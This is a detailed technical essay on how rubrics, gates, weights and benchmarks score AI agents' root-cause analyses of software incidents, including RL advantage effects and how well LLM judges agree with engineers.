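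Lv and colleagues prefer discounts because judges make mistakes, and a hard gate passes a mistake on to other items. How far the loss spreads depends on whether an item needs its prerequisite to be marked "met" or to have earned credit, which the formula above leaves open. The report that blames a surge of shoppers for exhausting the pool and then gets P1, P2 and S right scores 0.5 under summed scoring. A hard gate removes P1's credit because the report misses T. If a "met" mark on P1 is enough, P2 keeps its two points and the report scores 0.3. Otherwise P2 loses them too, and the report scores 0.1. Lv and colleagues' formula also passes the loss down the chain but reduces it at each step, which gives 0.35 with r at 0.5.

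All three gated scores are below C's 0.4. Report A would get the same scores if the judge misread one sentence and marked T as unmet, so a single error could lower the best report's score by as much as 0.7.

The prerequisites are also open to question. The later links in the surge report and in B are true, so a gate is better understood as a judgment that a true claim is less useful without its cause, and whether that is right depends on the reader.

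Some all-or-nothing rules affect more than a single item's score. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which trains models on tasks that combine images and text, labels some items "essential" and sets the whole score to zero if an answer fails one of them or only partly satisfies two. If T were the only essential item, A would keep its 0.8 and C its 0.4, but B would get nothing, even for the symptom. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* applies a narrower rule of this kind to incidents. Its judge rates the stated reason for each correct root cause at 0, 0.5 or 1, and gives zero for reasoning if the system found no correct root cause.

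Odmark and colleagues give partial credit within a single item. An agent that names an effect instead of the cause in the answer key, such as a slow processor instead of the wrong limit that slowed it, can get 35% of the diagnosis credit. Without this partial credit, about 17% of the runs that reasoned correctly scored zero on diagnosis.

### Counting from the trigger or from the symptom

The gates on P1 and P2 run forward from the trigger, so a report gets full credit for a link only if it identified the trigger correctly. The gates can also run backward from the symptom, so that P2 depends on S, P1 depends on P2, and T depends on P1. A then still scores 0.8, but B scores 0.5 and C scores 0.1.

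Backward counting resembles how people investigate. They start from failed purchases, find the timeouts in checkout, and work toward a cause. B is correct for the first link in that sequence and then goes wrong. C names a trigger but never connects it to the failed purchases, so a reader can't tell whether its writer understood the incident or only noticed a suspicious change in the push log.

Forward counting protects against reports that describe the visible end of a failure well but invent its beginning. Backward counting gives such a report credit for every link from the end back to the invented part. Neither direction is more faithful to the incident, since both use the same true links.

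### Small changes in weight

A designer who avoids gates can still reverse the order of B and C by changing the weights. Moving two points from D to T makes T worth 5 and D worth 0. The summed scores become 1.0 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.6 for C. A now has a perfect score without mentioning the alerts, because mentioning them no longer earns points. Moving anything more than half a point is enough to reverse B and C, because B originally leads by one point and each point moved takes one from B and gives one to C.

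Few people could justify a weight to within half a point, so it would be sensible to try several plausible sets of weights and see which reports change rank before relying on the ranking.

An item's effective weight may also differ from its nominal weight. Fan and colleagues define an item's *reward gain* as the judge's average score on answers that truly meet the item, minus its average score on answers that don't. The effective weight is the nominal weight multiplied by that gain. Suppose the judge marks T as met in 95% of reports that meet it and in 5% of those that don't, for a gain of 0.90. D is harder to check, so suppose its figures are 65% and 35%, for a gain of 0.30. If the judge is perfect on the other items, B averages 0.445 and C averages 0.455, so C moves ahead of B with the nominal weights unchanged.

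When Fan and colleagues used the true labels to rescale each item so that all the gains were equal, the share of sets that they ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because dividing by a small gain magnifies the judge's noise. A clearer version of D is probably a better remedy than rescaling.

### What each rule would teach

Treating A, B and C as one GRPO group gives these advantages:

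| Scoring rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed | 1.37 | −0.39 | −0.98 |
| Hard gate, counting forward | 1.39 | −0.93 | −0.46 |
| Hard gate, counting backward | 1.16 | 0.12 | −1.28 |
| All-or-nothing group of T, P1 and P2 | 1.36 | −0.34 | −1.02 |
| All-or-nothing, whole rubric | none | none | none |

For the summed scores, the mean is 0.567 and the standard deviation is 0.170, so A's advantage is (0.8 − 0.567) / 0.170, or about 1.37. The standard deviations here use the number of reports as the divisor, as Bay and Yearick do. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) uses one less than that number, which would shrink every advantage here by about 18%, or by 3% in a group of 16, without changing the order of the reports.

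Every rule except whole-rubric scoring teaches the model to write more reports like A, but the rules differ in how strongly they discourage B and C. Summed scoring discourages C about two and a half times as strongly as B, which teaches the model to favor a well-connected story with a false beginning over a correct trigger alone. The forward gate discourages B twice as strongly as C, which teaches the model to get the trigger right first. The all-or-nothing group discourages C three times as strongly as B because C gets no credit for its correct trigger.

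The backward gate actually gives B a positive advantage, so training would slightly reinforce even its false paragraph about the database upgrade.

These differences matter more on hard incidents, where the model may never produce a report like A. Suppose a group contains eight copies of B and eight of C. Summed scoring gives each B an advantage of 1 and each C an advantage of −1, and the forward gate reverses these values. Under a discounted gate with r at 0.51, B scores 0.402 and C scores 0.400. B's advantage is still 1 and C's is still −1, even though their scores differ by only 0.002.

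*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a study of recommendation models, describes the same problem with fractional rewards. If 40 people each named items they would recommend, a list that matches one person's choice can receive the same advantage as a list that matches an item everyone named. The study presents this as a worst case rather than the expected one. One response is to use Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In the group with r at 0.51, the advantages would be 0.001 and −0.001, which seems about right for a difference that nobody can justify.

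### Which engineer would prefer which report

At 14:30, with purchases still failing, the on-call engineer should prefer C because it names a push to undo. B points to a database upgrade, and undoing that would take time and leave the pool at 20. According to an article O'Reilly published in collaboration with Google, teams should restore service first, understand the outage afterward, and measure success by the time to mitigate. By that standard, the links missing from C matter very little. In Google Cloud's account of one incident, responders likewise looked for the cause in order to mitigate it, and traced it to a particular change in a release.

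*SREGym* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents diagnose and repair failures, offers some evidence that naming the wrong cause makes repair harder. After a correct diagnosis, the agents' repairs succeeded 68% to 89% of the time, depending on the agent. After a wrong one, the success rate was 25 to 46 percentage points lower. Part of that gap may exist because incidents that are hard to diagnose are also hard to repair. The agents sometimes recovered by noticing that the failure persisted and trying something else, but this took longer. In one set of runs, an agent averaged 3.82 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.88 after a correct one.

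The case for C isn't conclusive. The O'Reilly article recommends *generic mitigations*, such as adding capacity, because they work without a full understanding of the outage. An engineer who read B could have restored purchases with one of these while still believing the wrong cause.

A week later, the engineer who runs the postmortem review might reasonably prefer B. By then the team has undone the push and watched purchases recover, so everyone knows the trigger and C adds little. The recovery also contradicts B's explanation about the upgrade, so that mistake is easy to remove. The rest of B accurately explains why checkout failed and why nobody noticed for 25 minutes.

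According to *Postmortem Action Items* (Lunney, Lueder and Beyer, 2017), follow-up tasks from such a review at Google must at least cover mitigating and preventing future incidents, and should cover detection and other categories where relevant. P2 suggests a mitigation, such as letting checkout save an order and charge the customer later. D leads to a detection task. Lunney and colleagues prefer alerts on what users experience to alerts on one internal measure, so B's observation about checkout timeouts is a good place to start.

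This preference depends on the team already knowing the trigger. T leads to the preventive task, a check that stops a push from shrinking the pool so far, and Google reserves its highest priorities for tasks that directly address a root cause. If the service had recovered by itself and nobody knew why, B could lead the team to work on database upgrades while the next bad push went through. In that case, the reviewer should prefer C as well. An analyst who counts triggers across thousands of postmortems needs T and little else.

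The right scoring rule depends on what the report is for. A forward gate suits the on-call engineer because it ranks the report with the right trigger above the report with the wrong one. Summed scoring or a backward gate suits a reviewer who already knows the trigger. The weights should also depend on the report's purpose, since the on-call engineer has little use for D during the outage, while the reviewer may care about D more than T.

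Some evaluators avoid the choice by keeping the scores separate. *Diviner* (2026), which describes an AI system for investigating incidents in large-scale infrastructure, has a judge score separately whether the system found the exact cause, whether it usefully narrowed the search, and whether its claims follow from the evidence it cites. B would fail on the exact cause but could earn credit for narrowing the search, since it leads the reader to the connection between payments and its database. *SecRespond* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that respond to security breaches, tells its judge never to combine the detection and response-plan scores.

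Separate scores work well for people, who can apply their own priorities to them. But standard GRPO needs a single number for each report, so whoever trains the model has to decide in advance which engineer's priorities that number should reflect.

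## What benchmarks with injected faults show

All of these scoring rules need a reference answer, which someone has to reconstruct after a real incident from whatever records survive. Benchmark designers can skip part of that work by causing the failure themselves. They run a copy of a system, break one thing at a known time and record what follows, so they know the root cause before any AI agent starts looking for it.

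### From an injected fault to a labeled path

Most of these systems are demonstration applications, such as an online shop, made up of *microservices*, small programs that call one another over a network. The recordings, or *telemetry*, include logs, metrics such as processor load, and traces that follow a single request from service to service.

To turn the payments incident into a benchmark case, a tester would record normal traffic for a while, cut the connection pool to 20 at 14:02 and keep recording. The tester already knows the root cause, having introduced it, and finds the rest of the path by working forward from payments. Payments responded more slowly after 14:02, so the tester looks at the services that call it. Checkout's calls began to time out, so checkout joins the path. A product-search service that never calls payments and didn't change stays off it. An investigator has to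 work back from failed purchases to any of dozens of possible causes. The tester's job is much easier because the starting point is certain and only a few services depend on payments.

In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) labeled paths in roughly this way for 500 cases from RCABench, a benchmark of faults in a train-ticket booking system. The benchmark originally named only the root cause of each case. They combined the injection record with telemetry from before and after the injection and a map of which services call each other. They added a link between two services to the reference graph only if a call or a shared resource connected them and the telemetry showed something abnormal. Two reviewers then checked the graphs and accepted nearly all of them.

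Forward checking shows that checkout changed after payments did and that payments could have affected it, but not that checkout would have been fine without the change in payments. If the injected fault had also slowed a machine that both services run on, the slow machine might have made checkout time out. Cai, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis*, repeat each injection several times before accepting a case. Three engineers also review the proposed evidence separately, and a senior engineer resolves any disagreements. Repeating the injection makes coincidence less likely, but testing whether payments caused the change in checkout would take a run in which checkout can bypass payments.

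Many injected faults never become usable cases, and Cai and colleagues describe three ways this happens. Retries or automatic scaling can absorb the fault so that nothing fails. The fault can leave too little evidence for even an expert to trace it. It can also have an unintended effect, so that its label no longer describes what happened. For example, pressure on the processor can lead the system to kill a program for running out of memory.

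Some unusable cases get published anyway. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) screened 542 released cases from existing sources, and only 348 passed its eight rules. The most common reasons for rejection were an unclean period before the fault (69 cases) and a lack of evidence (56). Link items written from such cases have the same problems. If payments was already slow at 13:55, comparing the telemetry before and after 14:02 gives little evidence about the pool.

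### Scoring the answer without the path

Much of the later work builds on *OpenRCA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which contains 335 failures from a telecom database, a bank and an online market. *OpenRCA* describes all three as real-world systems, but *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) identifies the market, which supplies 148 of the cases, as an open-source application called Online Boutique.

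Each OpenRCA query requests one or more of three elements: when the failure started, which component it started in, and why. An answer gets 1 point if every requested element matches the label and 0 otherwise. None of the three elements is a causal link. The prompt also lists every possible component and reason, which makes those two elements multiple choice.

If a query on the payments incident required both the component and the reason, an agent that answered "payments, slow database queries" would get 0, the same as one that blamed the network. An agent that named the right component and reason would get 1 even if it concluded that checkout had overloaded payments. The best system in the original study used Claude 3.5 and solved 11.34% of the cases, a result that reflects 2024's models more than today's.

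OpenRCA's data can't easily support path labels. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) points out that the dataset provides neither the injection time nor a verified clean period, and a forward check needs both. Its queries also include the number of root causes to find, a hint that on-call engineers don't get.

The successor, *OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, June 2026), adds labels for the causal steps. It tests 11 models on 500 cases, and the results vary widely with the scoring method. Models found the exact set of root causes in 20.7% of cases. They named at least one correct service in 76.0%, and in 61.5% they also followed a verified path, as Lu and colleagues report.

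An answer can miss the exact set by leaving out a cause or by adding something that wasn't one, and an engineer would probably mind one mistake more than the other. The gap between 76.0% and 61.5% matters more for link items. In about one in five of the cases where a model named a correct service, it gave no verified path. Random guessing probably explains few of these cases, because in the 90 cases that *Free to Look, Free to Reason* selected for its own benchmark, a random guess would have a median 3.45% chance of being right. An educated guess, such as blaming whichever service looks busiest, could do far better without any understanding of how the failure spread.

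### Scoring nodes and links

Lu and colleagues measured the path in more detail in their study of RCABench. They ran nine agent frameworks, programs that let a language model query telemetry over many rounds, with Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus. They ran one of the nine again with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each of the ten configurations ran on 500 cases, for a total of 5,000 runs. At the end of each run, the agent named a root-cause service and drew a graph of how the failure had spread.

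Let V* be the set of services in the reference graph and E* its set of directed links, with V and E as the agent's versions. Then

node F1 = 2 |V ∩ V*| / (|V| + |V*|)

edge F1 = 2 |E ∩ E*| / (|E| + |E*|)

The bars mean "the number of items in", and ∩ means "in both sets". Both scores fall if the agent leaves something out or adds something wrong. Node F1 only checks which services appear, while edge F1 checks which service affected which.

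For the payments incident, the reference graph has two services and one link, from payments to checkout. An agent that reverses the link gets a node F1 of 1 and an edge F1 of 0. Report B from the previous section blames a database upgrade but is accurate after that, so it has one extra service and one extra link. Its node F1 is 0.8 and its edge F1 is 0.67. Report C, which names the push but no links, gets a node F1 of 0.67 and an edge F1 of 0.

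These scores are coarser than the rubric items. P1, the item about requests waiting for a free connection, describes something that happens inside payments, so a graph of services leaves it out. The graph leaves out T too, because it doesn't record what was wrong with payments or who changed it.

The best configuration, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the ThinkDepth.ai framework, named the right service in 90.0% of cases, with average F1 scores of 0.79 for nodes and 0.64 for edges. The weakest framework, mABC, named the right service in 42.6% of cases and had an edge F1 of 0.09, so it recovered almost none of the links.

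Even when agents named the right service, their average edge F1 never exceeded 0.67. Replacing Qwen with Claude in the same framework raised the share of correctly named services by 10.8 points, but edge F1 on those correct cases rose only from 0.66 to 0.67. Lu and colleagues conclude that agents often find the source of a failure but reconstruct only part of how it spread.

That seems right, but some of the ceiling may also come from the metric. The reference graph is the union of all the paths from the cause to the symptom. If a failure spread along two separate paths of two links each, and an agent traced one of them perfectly, every link it reported would be true, but its edge F1 would be 4/6, or 0.67. When Lu and colleagues coded the failed runs, they required a correct diagnosis to have evidence for at least one path, which is less strict than edge F1. An average F1 can't show how much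 of the shortfall comes from false links and how much from omitting true links the agent didn't need to report. A rubric that accepts any complete path would distinguish the two.

Longer chains were harder for most configurations. Lu and colleagues measured chain length as the shortest distance from the root cause to the service that raised the alarm. With Qwen, ThinkDepth.ai found the right service in 85.5% of cases at two links and 57.1% at five. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, fell from 89.5% to 57.1% with the same model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the decline largely disappeared, with 88.2% at two links, 96.8% at four and 85.7% at five. The percentages at five links are consistent with a group of only 21 cases, so they are imprecise. Still, it would be unwise to give later links more points on the assumption that they will always be harder.

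The best configuration also earned partial credit when it named the wrong service, averaging an edge F1 of 0.37. Right-or-wrong scoring gives a training method nothing to learn from in those cases, but a link score can at least vary.

### How the links go wrong

Lu and colleagues then read all 154 failed ThinkDepth.ai runs, 50 with Claude and 104 with Qwen, and recorded what went wrong in each. A run could have several faults.

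| Fault in the investigation | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen 3.5 Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Never tested the claimed link between caller and called service | 54.0% | 68.3% |
| Misread which side of a call the telemetry described, reversing the direction | 86.0% | 61.5% |
| Trusted the loudest anomaly without separating cause from symptom | 42.0% | 32.7% |
| Made no comparison with a healthy period | 26.0% | 51.9% |
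| Never checked that the cause came before the symptom | 4.0% | 8.7% |

The percentages are shares of failed runs, and Claude failed half as often as Qwen. Despite its 86.0% share, Claude reversed links in fewer runs overall, about 43 of 500 compared with about 64 for Qwen.

The figures for timing are low because agents nearly always checked that the suspected cause came first, but they still got the diagnosis wrong. This fits the earlier point that timing can rule out a cause but can't confirm one. An item that rewards a correct order of events would give points to many of these failed runs. An item that specifies direction, as P2 does with "because payments answered too slowly", would catch the most common fault in Claude's failed runs.

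An untested link is harder to catch with a rubric, because the agent may assert it correctly without having checked it and still get full credit under P2. Rewarding a grounded diagnosis requires a separate item, such as "The report cites the response times of checkout's calls to payments." A judge can mark this item from the report alone, but would need the record of queries to know whether the agent had looked at those times.

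Lu and colleagues also used their list of faults to design a remedy. They gave agents extra tools and prompts for profiling the available data, auditing themselves at the start and checking the draft diagnosis against the evidence. The share of correct services rose by between 3.5 and 35.1 points in each of the fourteen configurations they tried on two other benchmarks. On one of the two, the share of runs with untested links fell from 57.3% to 44.7%, but the share with misread direction didn't improve (11.8% before, 13.6% after). Telling agents to check a link seems to make them check more often, but not interpret the results better.

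A weaker test of the path produces much less useful scores. Riddell and colleagues counted a path as valid if each step followed a connection in a diagram of the system, even if the failure had not spread that way. In one setup on the OpenRCA market data, Llama 3.3, an older open model from Meta, gave a valid path with its first answer 54% of the time but the right location and fault type only 0.3% of the time.

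### Partial credit in practice

The 2026 benchmarks give partial credit in several ways, and small details of their formulas have large effects.

Cai and colleagues published two datasets. The first, AIOps 2025, has 400 cases and gives credit for the component, the type of fault and the evidence:

score = 100 × (0.4 × location + 0.4 × type + 0.1 × evidence + 0.1 × brevity)

Evidence is the share of expected clues, such as a metric name or a log keyword, that appear in the agent's list of reasoning steps. Brevity depends on n, the average number of steps in cases with the right location. It is 1 when n is at most 5 and e^(−(n−5)/5) when n is larger. To keep agents from padding their lists, the designers added the brevity score and count only the first 20 characters of each observation.

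An agent that names the right component and fault type in a few steps scores 90 even if it cites no relevant evidence. An agent that also covers every clue scores 100 if it takes five steps. If it takes ten, brevity falls to 0.37 and the score to 93.7, less than four points above the agent with no evidence. This scoring may be acceptable for a leaderboard, since most of the score measures the conclusion. Used as a reward, it would give a model little reason to support its conclusions, and the model would earn the points for naming a metric whether or not it understood the metric.

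The second dataset, RCA100, has 103 cases and gives 40 points for the component, 30 for the fault type and 30 for the process. A near miss on the component earns part of the 40. The process score is based on comparing the agent's causal chain and evidence with labels that usually require both a metric and a number. In one labeled case, which closely resembles the payments incident, errors in a payment service spread to checkout and then to order placement, and the agent has to find at least 882 errors at each step.

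Of these benchmarks, this one comes closest to scoring a chain link by link, but its labels don't always hold up when rechecked. Lu and colleagues looked for cases whose path had at least one link between services and telemetry to support every link, and only 57 of the 103 qualified.

Cai and colleagues cite as validation that more than 6,000 teams entered two competitions based on the datasets. So many entries show that the scoring works at scale and probably exposed errors in the labels, but they don't show that engineers would rank the reports in the same order as the scoring does.

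The judge in *Think Locally, Explain Globally* scores each stated reason 1, 0.5 or 0, and voids the score if no root-cause component is right. A reason gets 0.5 if it describes a similar resource or action but lacks a key detail. For the payments incident, "A configuration push changed the payments settings" would get 0.5, and a report that identified the pool limit would get 1. The reference answers also contain a full propagation chain, with a condition and an effect for each link, but the two main scores cover only the root-cause component and the reason for it. In the system's best results, the score for finding the component was 94.3% and the reasoning score was 90.2%. So an agent that finds the right component can usually identify what was wrong with it, which makes the trouble Lu and colleagues' agents had with links more notable.

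Another approach gives partial credit for naming a cause close to the true one. *CTBench* (Yan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on telecom networks, using recorded outputs from real maintenance cases instead of injected faults. Its taxonomy groups root causes into increasingly broad categories. An exact match earns 1, the same subtype 0.8, the same technical domain 0.6, the same broad family 0.4, and anything else 0. The benchmark uses this only as a secondary score for analyzing mistakes, which is sensible because causes that are close in the taxonomy can need different repairs. An agent that blames a router's inward-facing interface when the outward-facing one was misconfigured would earn 0.6, but an engineer who followed its advice would change the wrong setting.

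The taxonomy credit raised the four agents' identification scores by only 0.19 to 1.12 percentage points, while similar credit for naming a nearby device raised their location scores by 9.48 to 17.14 points. The agents often named a device close to the faulty one, but when they got the type of fault wrong, their answer was usually far from the correct type in the taxonomy.

*CTBench* also shows what all-or-nothing scoring hides. In its 28 tasks on links and interfaces, several interfaces are often shut down at once. The best agent, running GPT-5.5, scored 78.57% for identifying the kind of fault and 51.19% for locating it, but it got only 7.14% of those tasks exactly right. An engineer would find many of the other answers useful, though incomplete.

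### Edge Delta's two benchmarks

Edge Delta sells AI agents for on-call work, so it has an interest in how people measure them, but it publishes its scenarios and scoring code. Its *Can AI find the commit that broke prod?* tests whether an agent can find the commit that caused an incident among dozens or hundreds of harmless ones. Naming the right commit earns 1. Blaming a harmless commit that happened to go out near the start of the incident earns 0, even if the rest of the report is correct, because it sends the response team the wrong way. Any other wrong answer can earn up to 0.5 if it correctly identifies things like the failing service and the remedy. In eight of the 36 scenarios, no commit is to blame and the right answer is "none".

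In the results of October 24, 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon both scored 1.000, with all 108 of their trials correct, and nine of the 34 models scored 0.97 or more. The best models now almost always find the change that caused the incident in this kind of test, so a rubric that puts most of its weight on T can no longer distinguish between them.

The same models did much worse at describing how a failure spread. Edge Delta's *Can AI reconstruct the failure chain?* gives 0 for blaming a component that the failure only affected downstream, or for reversing cause and effect. An agent that names the right origin gets 0.5, plus up to 0.5 for the share of the chain it recovers. Other answers get a little credit. GPT-6 Astra led with 0.726 and Gemini 4 Argon scored 0.688, a difference well within the margin of error.

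GPT-6 Astra failed six of the 17 scenarios in all three attempts and passed the other eleven every time, so its failures were systematic. Edge Delta's plausible explanation for the hard scenarios in general is that the cause is often a shared resource, such as a machine or a network gateway, that doesn't appear in the diagram of which service calls which. The model could also be failing consistently because it draws the causal chain by a different convention from the person who labeled it. With only 17 scenarios, reading the six failures would be more informative than calculating another average.

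The next table applies these rules to reports B and C. The entries are estimates, since none of the benchmarks contains the payments incident.

| Scoring design | B: wrong cause, later links right | C: right cause, no links |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRCA, component and reason | 0 | 1 |
| AIOps 2025 | at most 10 of 100 | about 90 of 100 |
| RCA100 | under 30 of 100, plus any credit for a nearby component | at least 70 of 100 |
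| *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, reasoning | 0 | 1 |
| Edge Delta, guilty commit | 0 | 1 |
| Edge Delta, failure chain | a little | 0.5 |
| Edge F1 | 0.67 | 0 |

Every design except edge F1 ranks C first, often by a wide margin. That ranking suits an on-call engineer who needs something to undo. Edge F1 on its own suits only a reviewer who already knows the trigger, because it counts the false link from the database as a single error among several links.

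### Judging the repair instead

In *Executable Ground Truth*, Dhatri C and Yashwanth object that most benchmarks score an agent's description rather than its effect on the world. In their benchmark, TraceRoot, an agent reads the logs of a failing system and edits the faulty source file. A program then reproduces the incident from end to end to check whether the failure is gone. Because no judge reads a report, the agent gains nothing from sounding convincing.

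Of six models tested on five incidents, three repaired all five and three repaired one. The weaker models failed mainly because they never finished, which a grader of finished reports would miss. Five incidents are too few to rank good models, and half of the models already have full marks.

The argument is strong where the goal is to have an agent fix things. A working repair is also decent evidence that the agent found the cause, and better evidence than a judge's opinion of a written diagnosis, but it's incomplete. In the payments incident, an agent could increase checkout's timeout. Purchases would go through slowly and the test might pass, but the pool would still hold 20 connections. In SREGym, too, repairs sometimes worked after a wrong diagnosis.

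A repair test also doesn't measure most of what a postmortem is meant to achieve, such as whether the team will understand why checkout failed or why nobody noticed for 25 minutes. A designer could use the repair test to grade T and P1, where an executable check is possible, and use rubric items for the rest.

### What an injected fault leaves out

These benchmarks provide almost no evidence about detection gaps, because the agent's work starts after someone or something has noticed the failure. OpenRCA gives the agent a 30-minute window and the number of failures in it. AIOps 2025 provides a description of the anomaly. In RCA100, 90 of the 103 cases begin with an alert about a particular component, and Edge Delta's scenarios begin with a page. None of these scores covers item D, so a high score is no reason to trust a model's account of why monitoring failed.

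Even with careful labels, an agent can reach the right cause by a route the experts didn't label and get too little credit, as Cai and colleagues acknowledge. *CTBench* deals with this by excluding equivalent alternative commands from each task, which leaves one intended route. The best agent tested missed at least one expected check in 47 of the 60 diagnoses it got exactly right. Yan and colleagues take this as a sign that agents often don't gather the evidence engineers would want. They may be right, but the measure requires the exact command on the exact device, so a skilled engineer with different habits might also score badly.

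Injected faults also have a simple structure. Cai and colleagues describe theirs as relatively clean, with a single root cause and controlled settings, whereas production failures can combine several causes or build up slowly. A model that always settles on one cause, as Palcuie complains that Claude does, would lose no points for it on such a benchmark. By contrast, *CTBench* is based on real cases, and 60 of its 126 diagnosis tasks have two or more independent root causes.

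The designers also choose the mix of faults. In AIOps 2025, faulty code releases and misconfigurations account for 39 of the 400 cases, or just under 10%. At Google, pushes of new code or configuration triggered 68% of outages. Most of the other AIOps cases come from a tool that overloads a processor, drops network packets or stops a program. These faults have no natural trigger for the agent to find, because only the tester's command preceded them. Edge Delta's planted bad commit is better suited to testing T.

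The mix of fault types in a benchmark can change how models compare. On RCABench's resource faults, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right service 94% of the time and Qwen 75%. On its web request faults, Qwen found it 88% of the time and Claude 87%. A company whose outages mostly resemble the web request faults would learn little from the overall gap of 10.8 points between the two models. It would do better to weight each fault type's results by how often that type occurs in its own postmortems, if the benchmark has enough cases of each.

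## How far graders and engineers agree, item by item

A benchmark compares a report with a label, but engineers who read the same report may disagree with the benchmark's mark and with each other. Disagreement among engineers limits how closely any judge can match them as a group.

### Two engineers and two judges on twelve incidents

The study closest to grading incident reports is *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026), which describes an AI system that investigates software failures in Volvo's driverless haulage trucks for mining. The researchers tested it on 12 past incidents with known fixes. For each incident, the system produced three ranked explanations and an *event chain*, a timeline of the log messages and signals that seemed relevant. Two engineers from the driving-software team rated each explanation for correctness and each event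 chain for usefulness and clutter, on scales from 1 to 5, for a total of 60 ratings per engineer. Two AI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rated the same 60 items with the same instructions.

The researchers measured agreement with *Krippendorff's alpha*:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement between the raters, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if their ratings were shuffled at random. Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The version for ordered scales treats ratings of 1 and 5 as a much bigger disagreement than ratings of 4 and 5, while plain kappa treats both disagreements the same.

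| Pair | Correctness, alpha | Correctness, identical ratings | Usefulness, alpha | Clutter, alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two engineers | 0.33 | 31% | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Lenient engineer and GPT | 0.41 | 25% | 0.34 | −0.14 |
| Lenient engineer and Claude | 0.63 | 28% | 0.35 | −0.51 |
| Strict engineer and GPT | 0.45 | 39% | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Strict engineer and Claude | 0.33 | 31% | −0.07 | −0.43 |

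Seegers and colleagues report the share of identical ratings only for correctness. Their case-by-case results show that the engineers agreed exactly on the usefulness of six of the 12 event chains. The number of identical clutter ratings can't be worked out from those results.

Somewhat surprisingly, the engineers agreed less about whether an explanation was correct than about whether a timeline was useful, in large part because one engineer was stricter. That engineer's correctness ratings were 0.47 points lower on average, and they accepted nothing the other had rejected. If an incident counts as solved when at least one explanation gets a 4 or a 5, the lenient engineer found nine solved and the strict one found four. They agreed on seven of the 12 incidents, for a kappa of about 0.29.

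Claude agreed with the lenient engineer on all 12 of these verdicts and with the strict one on only seven. A company that checked its judge against one engineer could have reported either 100% or 58% agreement, depending on which engineer it used. Claude had written the explanations it was judging, so it may have favored its own work. GPT was closer to the strict engineer, matching nine of that engineer's 12 verdicts.

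The correctness scale combines the defect and the mechanism into one score, while a rubric would score them separately. A 5 means the right defect and the right mechanism, a 4 means the right defect with a flawed mechanism, and a 3 means only a contributing factor or the right subsystem. In one incident, a safety guard stopped a truck from tipping out its load because the trailer was leaning too far. After a remote restart, the truck finished unloading at the same angle because the restarted guard reported a safe angle until a timer ran out. The system's top explanation identified the faulty function and the restart. The lenient engineer gave it a 4 and the strict one a 3, and that difference determined whether the incident counted as solved. Separate items for the defect and the mechanism would show what the two engineers disagreed about, but the study didn't test whether they would reduce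 the disagreement.

The results support scoring the cause and the explanation separately. In three incidents, the system named a file or module that the real fix had changed, but neither engineer accepted its account of why the failure happened. In another, it named none of the right locations, but both engineers accepted its top explanation. That fix changed 17 files, so matching file names was a poor test.

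The scores in the clutter column are a reason to avoid items on style. Both judges gave the event chains a median of 4, while both engineers gave a median of 3 (higher means less clutter). An item such as "The report contains little irrelevant detail" would probably reflect the judge's tolerance for clutter more than the engineers'.

Twelve incidents from one company are limited evidence. These engineers could also see the fix and may have worked on it, advantages an on-call engineer would not have.

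### When high agreement means little

*From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (Porbeck, Adriano and Giese, 2026) reports a more encouraging result on explanations of software bugs. Twelve people, mostly computer science graduate students, marked 24 explanations as pass or fail on four criteria. Three judge models marked the same explanations.

| Criterion | Judges matched people | People passed | Judges passed |
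|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the problem | 86% | 91% | 93% |
| Gives a clear causal chain | 74% | 78% | 93% |
| Suggests usable next steps | 88% | 90% | 96% |
| Is brief | 58% | 58% | 90% |

The pass rates undermine Porbeck and colleagues' conclusion that judges are a reliable stand-in for people on cause and action, and less so on brevity, although the raw agreement percentages fit it. A judge that passed every explanation would have matched people 91%, 78%, 90% and 58% of the time on the four criteria, slightly more than the real judges' average on each. Kappa is between −0.02 and 0.16 for every judge on every criterion.

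The vote shares also imply that each of the 24 explanations got a pass from at least half of the participants on the first three criteria. The sample therefore contained no explanation whose causal chain most participants rejected, so it can't show whether a judge would catch one.

There is some evidence that the scores predict whether a repair will work. With one of the models, DeepSeek-V3.2, and three kinds of debugging information, repairs that followed the best-scoring quarter of explanations passed the test 89% of the time, compared with 34% for the worst quarter. But an easy bug is easier both to explain and to fix, so differences in bug difficulty may account for part of that gap.

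The labels for the failure paths in RCABench have a similar problem in a milder form. When two reviewers checked the 500 path graphs for Lu and colleagues, they agreed on 97.4% of them, but kappa was only 0.59. One accepted 96.8% of the graphs and the other 96.6%, so

pₑ = 0.968 × 0.966 + 0.032 × 0.034 ≈ 0.936

κ = (0.974 − 0.936) / (1 − 0.936) ≈ 0.59

Two people who accepted graphs at those rates without looking at them would still have agreed about 94% of the time. One reviewer rejected 16 graphs and the other rejected 17. Both rejected the same 10, fewer than half of the 23 that at least one of them rejected. The labels may still be very good, because few graphs were in doubt, but the 97.4% agreement isn't evidence that reviewers can reliably tell a bad path from a good one.

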